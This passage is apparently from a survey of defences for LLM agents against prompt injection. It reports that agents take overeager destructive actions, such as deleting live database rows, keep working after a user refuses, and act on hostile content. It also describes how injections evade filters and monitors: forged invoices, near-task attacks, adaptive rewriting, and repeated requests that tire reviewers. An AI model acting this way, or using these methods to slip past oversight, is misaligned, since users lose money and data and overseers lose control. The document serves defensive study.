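| AgentSight | Model's replies and system activity | One attack, detected | Not measured | During the run, without blocking |
| AlignmentCheck | Reasoning and actions with the user's goal | 83% of attacks | 2.5% | During the run, and can stop it |
| AgentTracer | Reasoning and tool calls with the user's request | Traces known incidents | – | Afterwards |

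Very little of this evidence measures FASA's check directly. AlignmentCheck and AgentTracer have accuracy figures but don't record system activity, while AgentSight records system activity but has no accuracy figures. None of the three experiments shows how many attacks a system would stop by intervening when an agent's reasoning doesn't match the resulting system activity. The case for FASA's design therefore depends mostly on whether its premises hold, which other researchers have tested separately.

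### Who can read the trace

The design needs a trace that someone can read. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain why AI companies hesitate to release raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, a group that wouldn't include an ordinary business that runs an agent.

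The company that provides the model has the raw reasoning trace but usually can't observe the files and processes on a customer's computer. The customer can observe those but may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or none. AgentSight can't recover the missing reasoning, because it captures only what the provider sends. The full design is easiest to implement for a company that runs its own model on its own machines.

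A raw trace can also be hard to read. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving subagents, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because outsiders would have struggled to understand the original. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and note that Google DeepMind already reports something similar.

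A greater concern is that models may not need to write down as much of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, called monitoring models' reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the difficulty of maths problems that models could solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

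This matters for agents because most harmful tool calls are simpler than a 40-minute maths problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that the trace contain the incriminating reasoning whenever a harmful action *requires* reasoning. An agent may not need any reasoning to attach the wrong file to an email. The trend also extends beyond one model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that AISI's tests of frontier models found many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

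### Whether the trace explains the action

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. Davies and Bearman describe two ways a trace can be unfaithful without any intent to deceive. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. Or it may need the space that writing provides to do its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) applies the first point to agents, whose plans and reasons for using a tool may be justifications written after the fact.

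*Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models used hints they were given but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. An agent could similarly act on a hostile email without mentioning it, which would make the email's influence harder to find. The figure comes from older models answering questions, however, and current agents may do better or worse. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that audits relying on traces are unsound if the traces don't reflect the actual computation. AgentTracer partly avoids this problem by requiring a successful tool call behind each link, but a logged call shows only that the agent acted and doesn't explain why.

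The evidence on whether agents act on their decisions is more encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker, where software can check each decision. When the models stated their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Wang also used simple phrase matching to extract the decision from the free text of the reasoning. The apparent inconsistency rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite, mostly because the method picked out the wrong sentence. For example, a player may write that it could call but that raising is stronger, and phrase matching may record either action. A good language model would parse the reasoning better, but a large share of a mismatch detector's alarms could still come from misreading the trace.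 Asking the agent to state each intended action in a fixed format should help.

The bigger inconsistency was between the reasoning and the decision. In one example, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, stated a rule that required it to raise at that level, and then decided only to call because the hand seemed marginal. It made this kind of error in 218 of 1,928 decisions (about 11%) without being attacked, and was almost always too cautious. A detector that compared an agent's full reasoning with its actions might therefore raise many alarms over ordinary reasoning errors. Comparing only the final decision with the action would raise few alarms but also catch little.

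*Mind the GAP* tracks cases in which an agent identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden call anyway. A monitor can detect these cases because the warning is explicit in the reasoning. A monitor that compared only the agent's decision with its call would miss them if the agent noted the risk and then decided to go ahead, because the decision and the call would match.

### Whether a checker should read the reasoning

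Auto mode's judge never reads the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wants it to judge the agent only by its actions. An agent might write that a file is "definitely agent-owned" or that the user implicitly approved a deletion, and a judge that reads this could accept it. Overeager agents are a particular problem because they usually treat their actions as helpful and can give sensible-sounding reasons for them.

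This choice has some experimental support, because Anthropic's judge performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. But Anthropic added the two together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the drop, and the company didn't publish the size of the drop. The test also used a judge that decides whether to allow a call, rather than one that looks for contradictions between the reasoning and the call.

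Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that attackers can evade alignment checks like LlamaFirewall's even when advanced models perform them.

Some evidence of wrongdoing appears only in an agent's reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to that reasoning. Access helped when an agent described a secret side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The paper's main monitor still uses only actions, because reasoning traces may be missing or unfaithful.

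*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors scored much lower when they couldn't read the reasoning. This is limited evidence about agents because the models were small, and the "action" in the tasks examined most closely was a written answer, which often got shorter and left out its explanation. A monitor can see that a tool call deleting a database is alarming without an explanation.

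OpenAI monitors the full record of its internal agents, including their reasoning, and has extended a similar system to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's outside customers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes such monitoring would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had it been running. This is OpenAI's retrospective judgement of its own system, so it deserves less weight than a test.

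Anthropic describes action checks and reasoning monitors as complementary, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An action check can block a dangerous call whatever the agent wrote beforehand, and a reasoning monitor can catch a bad purpose behind calls that look harmless. The two should probably be kept separate, with the monitor able to raise an alarm but not to cancel a block from the action check, so that a persuasive reasoning trace can't get a blocked call approved. This produces more false alarms, because the system stops whenever either check flags a problem.

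### When the agent is sincerely deceived

In the hard invoice case, the email contains only a plausible invoice with the attacker's account number. The agent might reason that the user wants to pay the plumber, that the invoice is for £180, and that it should send the money to the account shown. It then calls the payment tool with exactly those details, and the computer opens a connection to the user's bank.

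Suppose a false email leads an agent to pay someone else when it is trying to pay the user's plumber. The reasoning fits the user's goal, the tool call fits the reasoning, and the system activity fits the call, so every comparison passes. Even a perfectly faithful reasoning trace wouldn't help, because it would contain the same mistake. These comparisons check only whether the agent is consistent with itself, so they can't reveal that the email is wrong.

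The trace's one modest use here is to prompt extra checks. If the agent writes that it took the account number from the email, software could check the number against the user's saved payees. A provenance label would give the same information more reliably, since it doesn't depend on the agent mentioning the source.

### Storage, privacy and computing costs

Reasoning traces can contain very private material. Ying and colleagues found that OpenClaw often kept its intermediate "thoughts" in unencrypted files on the user's computer. These files could include passwords for online services and psychological profiles of the user. An intruder, or an agent tricked into reading its own memory folder, could collect them all at once.

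Monitoring creates another copy of the data an agent handles. AgentSight records the decrypted traffic between the agent and its model, including any email or document the agent sends. If the second model, which analyzes these records, runs on another company's servers, that company receives the data too. An operator could reduce the risk by encrypting the records, removing passwords and deleting old traces, but AgentTracer's method needs the logs to be kept until someone notices an attack. The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter them, which would be false for OpenClaw's logs if they stayed in the ordinary folder that Ge found.

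The computing cost depends mainly on how much a model has to read. AgentSight slows the agent's own work by 2.9%, but Zheng and colleagues don't report what the second model costs to run. OpenAI describes the cost of monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use as "significant". A smaller operator could save money by sending only the riskier sessions to the second model, but it would need a cheaper way to identify them.

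## Asking a person to approve actions

All three designs leave some decisions to the user. CaMeL prompts the user when a payment's account number comes from an email, Progent prompts before it widens an agent's permissions, and Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. When a reasoning monitor stops an agent, someone still has to decide whether it may continue. A bad call that a check correctly flags will still run if the user approves it without reading it.

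### What the prompt contains and what a refusal does

Products differ in when and how they ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or let a person change the details of a call before it runs.

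The prompt often contains little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show one line with the raw command, and some products show only "Allow this action?" Even a short command can have effects that its text doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports examined in that paper, 31 involved uninformative prompts. Another 80 involved users who had let the agent run everything without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

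A refusal usually blocks one call and leaves the agent free to try another way to do the task, which helps if the new way avoids the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want approval prompts to distinguish refusing an action ("don't read my passwords file") from ruling out an approach ("don't do anything that needs my password"). To enforce the broader refusal, a system would have to store it and check later calls against it, which is as hard as interpreting any other instruction.

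### How often people say yes

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In 25% of interactive sessions, the prompts were off from the start. About 62% of users had at some point switched off all prompts or just those for shell commands.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users rejected plans more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presented. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates doesn't measure how well people notice danger.

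In two surveys, developers admitted to approving some actions without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

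Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they can't establish causation, but they make it doubtful that warning people about incidents would be enough.

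### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

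The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, an improvement of about half a percentage point over auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, since testers missed most of the planted commands even at the start. The decline may be partly a selection effect. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized where in the session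 the planted command appeared.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer might read more carefully when her own database is at risk. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after catching one. The commands were blatant, which probably helped auto mode, since it missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in a post announcing that the product would become the default. The post didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked. These limitations don't make it likely that careful human review would close a gap of 75 percentage points, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work.

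Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### People who expect an attack

An independent source suggests that people can do much better when they are looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught 66% of the threats. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands, whereas threats are rare in real work.

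This vigilance also led players to block safe commands. They refused a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Extra information didn't reliably help. The most frequently missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. The game's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, but players approved the command 65% of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a related problem among 36 people overseeing an agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many.

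### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe, without an explicit request from the user, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

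Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would tend to put the most dangerous work in the manual group.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so comparing the overall harm in the two modes requires their flagging rates, which Anthropic did not publish. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the harm found would amount to 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. The result fits the claim that auto mode is safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study with planted commands.

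### Rules that postpone the decision

Users could in principle avoid most prompts by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised the scripted day of 18 actions. The first group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went beyond the day's goals. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

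The rules gave the weakest protection, letting through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% when people approved every action and 46% with the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but after counting the time spent setting the rules, the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

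Private information is the clearest example. None of the user's requests that day required it, so choosing "never" would have blocked both unrequested reads without interfering with any requested task. Of the 35 people in the group, 23 chose "ask" instead, and they approved 70% of those reads.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A person who knowingly agrees to let the agent buy $12 travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even if she didn't originally ask for it. The study shows that approval prompts often fail to hold an agent to the original request, but not that every approval was a mistake. No real money or data was at stake, and the experiment can't show why the group with rules approved more.

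### Repeated requests and simulated reviewers

An attacker who can trigger many approval prompts can get a bad request past even a careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and her errors are independent. The chance that she approves at least one of 20 bad requests is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real errors aren't independent. A suspicious first request might put her on guard for the rest, or a long series might wear her down.

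Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that it wears her down. In their simulation, a reviewer catches a bad request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

Here *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the attack. With no legitimate requests, a reviewer who starts at 90% falls to about 44% after ten. These numbers are assumptions and don't come from observing people.

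The table gives results for the simulated worst case, in which the model obeys every injection. The monitor is the task-bound one.

| Set-up | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with approval for severe actions | 0% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with approval also when untrusted data are involved | 0% | 0.26 |
| The same, with at most one request | 0% | 0.04 |
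| Reviewer without a monitor | 100% | 10.00 |
| Reviewer without a monitor, at most two requests | 37.4% | 4.40 |
| Reviewer without a monitor, at most one request | 17.3% | 2.25 |

After the agent had read untrusted data, asking a person to approve less severe actions, such as writing a report, cut the share of successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%. This required about 0.57 requests per harmless task. Asking about severe actions added no benefit because the monitor had already blocked all the severe attacks. The system needs provenance labels to choose when to ask, and the simulation assumed that they survived 95% of the time. When the labels failed completely, the benefit of asking disappeared, but the monitor still limited harm.

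The cap is an ordinary software rule that limits an attacker's chances by refusing all further requests in an episode once the reviewer has received a set number. But it applies to one episode at a time, so an attacker who sends a hostile email every day gets a new chance every day. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 90% of bad requests. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a single bad request would succeed 86% of the time.

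*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), another simulation, assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system referred every action to her, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. It is plausible that asking more questions can make a system less safe, but here that result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted a fatigue curve to data from people who review agents.

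### Questions a person can answer

Asking a person is most useful when she has information the software lacks. A user knows what she meant by "clean up my branches" and whether she still wants the old backup. She can't easily tell whether a line of code leaks data, but a sandbox can prevent the leak without asking her. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Anthropic found sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

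In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming only at the end. These results are evidence about convenience rather than security, though asking early can also stop a mistake before other steps depend on it.

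Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that deleting a file with a backup looks different from deleting the only copy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers miss. The results would show whether approval works as a safeguard in that office, which no general study can establish.

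For the plumber's invoice, a plainly worded approval prompt should be enough in the easy case if the user reads it, because she knows she didn't ask the agent to send her files to anyone.

In the hard case, "Pay £180 to account 40718823?" is a bad question because she probably doesn't know the plumber's account number, and if she checks the invoice, she will find the attacker's number there. It would be better to tell her that the account differs from the one she paid in May, and ask her to ring the plumber on a phone number she already has. She could still click "yes" without calling, but she would know what to check and how.

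## How the designs compare under attack

Most of the success rates given so far come from developers testing their own systems, each against a different set of attacks. Independent tests are scarcer, but several from 2026 ran the same attacks against two or more systems. The systems often did worse in these than in their developers' tests. Some testers tuned their attacks to the defence, while others gave the agent harder tasks or used attacks that resembled the user's own request.

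### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's stock attack is a fixed, public text. A developer who keeps testing a filter against it will probably tune the filter to that text, even unintentionally. The score then measures how well the filter handles one known attack, whereas a real attacker who fails with one text will write another. Narisetty and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers used adaptive attacks to break most of twelve published defences, usually more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on prompting, training or filtering, so the result left open whether systems that restrict an agent's actions, such as Progent and CaMeL, would fail too.

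Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo so that adaptive testing could become routine. A model rewrites the attack text over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. The team tested ten defences on five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Attack success rose most sharply against PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences that look like injections. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the stock attack never got past PIGuard, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

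One of those successes resembled the forged plumber's invoice. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed the stock attack, but it also removed so much of the bill that the agent could not pay it. The adapted attack read like an ordinary bill with a new account number, so PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

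Systems that restrict actions held up better. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 7.7% with Progent, 6.4% with DRIFT, 4.4% with ROPE and none with CaMeL. ROPE tracks where each sensitive argument came from and blocks the call if the source is untrusted. In the banking setting, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the five models, while up to 10.4% did against Progent and up to 11.8% against DRIFT. These results fit the systems' designs, since CaMeL can refuse an account number because of its source, while Progent and DRIFT mostly check whether the payment suits the request.

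CaMeL also completed the fewest tasks when there was no attack, at 26.3%, compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent, 63.2% for Progent, 59.6% for ROPE and 49.1% for DRIFT. ROPE's result is the most attractive of these, but members of the AutoDojo team also helped to develop ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, so this isn't an independent test of those three.

The adaptive rates are better read as minimums. Ma and colleagues counted only newly written attacks, even where the stock text worked better, as it did against Progent (8.2%). An attacker could use whichever text worked. To save money, they also tuned the attacks against defenses in which a cheaper model wrote Progent's rules and DRIFT's plans, then measured success with GPT-4o writing them.

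Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test of Progent. The open-weights model Qwen2.5-7B ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the test three times. The stock attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their hand-written adaptive attack, aimed at the rule-writing model, succeeded in 2.6%.

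An adaptive attack that succeeds less often than the stock one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their wording made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the same text against an undefended agent, which would have helped to settle this. The difference is also small in absolute terms. On Slack, the rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2%, a difference of about three attacks out of 40. No attack succeeded in the workspace setting, even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. Without that setting, the three rates would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

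The test shows that Progent can work when a weak model writes its rules. But task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

### Open-ended tasks and shell commands

AgentDyn is a harder benchmark, with 560 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal. Its 60 tasks involve GitHub, online shopping and daily life. In 12 of them, the user doesn't specify the action, which instead depends on something the agent will read. Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used are like this.

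Progent kept most of its task completion on AgentDojo but little of it on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and 12.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. On the daily-life tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded more often (28.5%) than user tasks did (5%). DRIFT completed 18.3% of AgentDyn's tasks and let through 7.7% of adaptive attacks. ROPE did better on both measures, completing 43.3% of tasks and letting through 2.9% of attacks.

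Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, because it would have needed extensive new policies for each setting. They instead cite the AgentDyn developers' own result, in which CaMeL let through no attacks with any model. This is weak evidence of security, because CaMeL also completed no tasks with any of them.

Open-ended requests also help the attacker. On AgentDojo with an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the stock attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 63.9% where the agent had to look up details, and 87.5% where the content determined the action. PIGuard had the same weakness under adaptive attack, with rates of 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2%. Progent and DRIFT mostly avoided it because they often allowed only reading on the open-ended tasks, which also prevents the agent from doing the work. In the one exception, adaptive attacks on Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash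 succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases (20.8%) where the content determined the action, compared with 4.6% of cases overall.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that act only by typing shell commands. Progent's rules fit these agents poorly because they are written for named tools with separate arguments. A rule can limit an email tool to one recipient, but a single shell command can run several programs and send data to several places. The team therefore wrote a new version of Progent that splits each command into its parts and checks them against a list of what the task should need. They also built a simple gate based on one of CaMeL's principles, that policy should come only from the user's request. The gate lacks CaMeL's separate planning and reading models and its custom interpreter.

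Neither version clearly reduced attack success. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 46.5% without a defence and 43.0% with either version. The shell version of Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models on which the team measured it. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, it fell from 54.0% to 17.0%.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the shell version of Progent. It is hard to see why a list of permitted commands would make a model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but the spending limit on each run may explain the rise. Nguyen and colleagues warn that Sonnet's low undefended rate in the main benchmark came from runs that the limit had cut short. If blocked commands changed how far the runs got, they could also have changed how many attacks succeeded before the runs ended.

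The success rates are also uncertain because GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each attack had succeeded, missed 24 of 60 successes in a check against human reviewers. The true rates are probably higher, though the same judge scored every version. Nguyen and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to their own adaptations. Their results are good evidence that moving these designs to a shell is difficult, but they don't show that the original systems fail.

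The most effective measure in the main INFUSE comparison was much simpler. It marked the user's request as the only source of instructions and repeated this rule after every step. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack, it reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. But the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and adaptive attackers broke defences of this kind in 2025.

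### Injections that stay close to the user's task

Intent verification is easiest when an attacker wants something unrelated to the user's request, such as having the agent forward her files when she asked it to pay a bill. In a near-task injection, the attacker instead tries to change how the agent carries out the request. The agent calls a tool the user wanted it to call, when she would expect it to, but with a wrong amount, recipient or message. A check that only tests whether the action is relevant will pass this call. Near-task attacks are therefore a better test of whether a system can verify intent.

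*Beyond Instruction Override* contains 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In one, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says the order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. In every case, the agent can find the right answer because the request names the source that settles the question.

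This makes the benchmark's cases easier than the forged invoice. The invoice would fit the benchmark if the user had added "use the account in my saved payees". As she worded her request, the email was the only source for the account number. The benchmark would probably classify the forged number as misinformation, which it excludes because detecting misinformation requires independent evidence.

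The team tested each defence with five models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5). Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average. Progent reduced this only to 15.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while task completion without attacks fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. DRIFT reduced attack success to 7.0%, with completion at 88.9%.

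DRIFT's plan contributed little to that result. Its filter for planted instructions, used alone, gave 6.6% attack success and 98.0% completion, so adding the plan and checklist lowered completion by about nine percentage points without improving security. They added no security because the checks rarely blocked an attacked call. In the logs for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT's checks blocked three of 57 attacked calls, and Progent blocked eight of 116. All of these blocks came from checks on the arguments, while checks on the choice of tool caught nothing because the user's task needed the tool the agent was using.

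The filter has a related weakness. With the same two models, it fully removed 78% to 85% of attacks that gave the agent a new goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. A false account number in an invoice belongs to the second kind.

Two other defences provide context for Progent's result. Repeating the user's request after each tool result cut attack success to 10.4%, with 98.5% of tasks completed. This probably worked partly because the request named the right source, so repeating it reminded the agent where to look. ARGUS allows a consequential call only if the request or apparently normal content supports it. It cut attack success to 9.8%, but only 78.9% of tasks were completed. Like a judge that reads tool results, ARGUS has to determine which content is trustworthy.

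CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate, at 1.3%, but completed just 13.3% of tasks. An agent that completes few tasks has fewer chances to do harm, such as issuing a wrong refund. Under attack, CaMeL had about one successful attack for every eleven completed tasks, compared with one for every five for the undefended agent. By that crude measure, it halved the danger, although it cut the attack success rate thirteenfold. The measure is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because some tasks failed when it stopped an attack. But these figures can't establish how much of the low attack success rate came from recognising bad data and how much from inactivity.

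The benchmark used fixed attacks, and the team adapted each defence to the team's own agent. Results could differ with attacks tuned to each defence or with the defences' original software.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found that near-task attacks, which keep most of a correct answer but make it wrong or harmful, also work on models that resist ordinary injections. For example, a planted instruction might change the starting time in a workshop announcement from 10 to 11. Each attacker had three attempts. Across seven models, on language tasks such as summarising and answering questions, attacks aiming for a wrong answer had success rates 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than attacks with unrelated goals. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection, the rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%.

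Aiming for harmful results, such as the disclosure of a private phone number, raised success by only 1.7 to 17.3 points. Models therefore seem better at resisting recognisably harmful changes than merely false ones. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a false account number looks no more harmful than a true one. Both kinds of near-task attack also beat the unrelated ones for every model on agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Gong and colleagues generated the attacks with a model that was given the correct answer, which an outsider writing an email would not have.

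*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such gaps before an attacker does. It sorts injections by nine yes-or-no questions, including whether the injection is on the user's topic, whether its source counts as trusted, whether it changes the agent's memory and whether it tries to change the agent's choice of tool. Each pair of questions has four possible combinations of answers, which makes 144 across all pairs. Of these, 13%, or about 19, had no test case in any of nine widely used benchmarks.

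That figure understates the problem for any one system, because developers usually report only one or two benchmarks. Chang and colleagues also generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases to cover missing categories, and some variants succeeded where the originals had failed. A developer could use the categories to state what a defence covers. For instance, provenance labels limit what an outsider's email can do, but not what a hostile email from a colleague the system trusts can do.

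### How much of the resistance comes from the model

Changing the model can reduce successful attacks more than adding a defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.4% of runs on undefended GPT-4o-mini but only 1.8% on undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defence tested on Haiku would therefore look excellent, and readers could see how little it had been able to add only if its developer also reported the undefended rate.

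Anthropic's auto mode uses a judge model to check an agent's riskier calls. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to evaluate it. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attack attempts against each Claude model succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance.

The evaluation can't show how much auto mode added. At the 0.09% success rate without auto mode, 720 attempts would produce an average of 0.65 successes. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 52% even if auto mode did nothing. Seeing none is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which is higher than the rate without auto mode. Detecting an improvement on 0.09% would take many thousands of attempts, or attacks that succeed more often against the model alone.

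Rates this low can still matter to someone whose agent reads thousands of strangers' messages. At 0.09% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated attempts do raise the chance of success. Narisetty and colleagues cite an adaptive test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. Attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

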